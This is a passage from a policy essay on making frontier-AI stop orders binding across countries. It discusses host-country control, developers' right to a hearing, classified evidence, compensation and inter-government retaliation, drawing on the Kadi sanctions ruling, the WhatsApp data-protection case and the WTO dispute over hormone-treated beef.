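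Host countries may have less control to lose than they think. No host government consented to the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A treaty that required the home authority to give them notice and reasons would increase host governments' influence over stop orders, even if it limited their freedom in other ways.

### The developer's right to a hearing

Binding findings can also leave a company with nobody to appeal to. Each host country can say that it only applied another country's decision, while the authority that made the finding can say that it never acted outside its own territory.

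The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2008. The UN Security Council had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU had frozen his assets as the UN required. The court annulled the EU measure against him because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a proper chance to answer it. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests to be removed from the list. A frontier AI developer has far more money for lawyers than most people on a sanctions list, and courts are unlikely to give it fewer rights.

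A workable agreement could let the developer challenge the facts in the country that made the finding, and each remedy in the country that imposed it. If a court in the first country rejected the facts, every country's stop based on them would end. In an emergency, the hearing could take place a few days after the stop. It would have to be quick. WhatsApp waited more than four years just to learn that it could challenge the European Data Protection Board's decision against it.

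Classified evidence makes a finding harder to challenge. A court could let lawyers with security clearance examine the evidence for the developer, as British courts do in some national security cases, but foreign courts might not see it at all. An agreement to make findings binding should also say who pays for a mistake. If one authority's error shut a company out of five markets, the company could reasonably ask for compensation for all five, and the risk of having to pay it might make a small country reluctant to issue any warning.

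### Retaliation between governments

The dispute over hormone-treated beef shows that a government may stand by its own judgement of a risk, even at a financial cost and after an international body has ruled against it. The EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization ruled that it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, so in 1999 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on about $117 million a year of European goods. The two sides settled in 2009, with the EU agreeing to import more untreated beef.

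Trump has already threatened the EU over its fine against Google, which involved a single jurisdiction. A binding stop on a frontier model would put much more money at stake. If a Spanish finding closed five markets at once, the United States would have a stronger reason to punish Spain. A joint decision would be harder to punish, because the United States would have to confront every country that had confirmed it.

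Governments might also misuse a binding stop to help their own companies. An authority could flag a competitor's model shortly before a local developer launched a similar one, and the error rates in the earlier calculation don't account for deliberate false alarms. Members could require each authority to apply the same test to its own country's models, and count a confirmation only if at least one of the countries behind it had no competing developer. Trager and his co-authors similarly propose designing their organisation's board to stop governments from using the organisation for other political ends.

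These safeguards would not protect a host from losing access to other American models. If Washington considered a stop unfair, it could respond with another order like the one in June. A country whose hospitals and banks all relied on American developers would struggle to enforce even a finding it believed correct.
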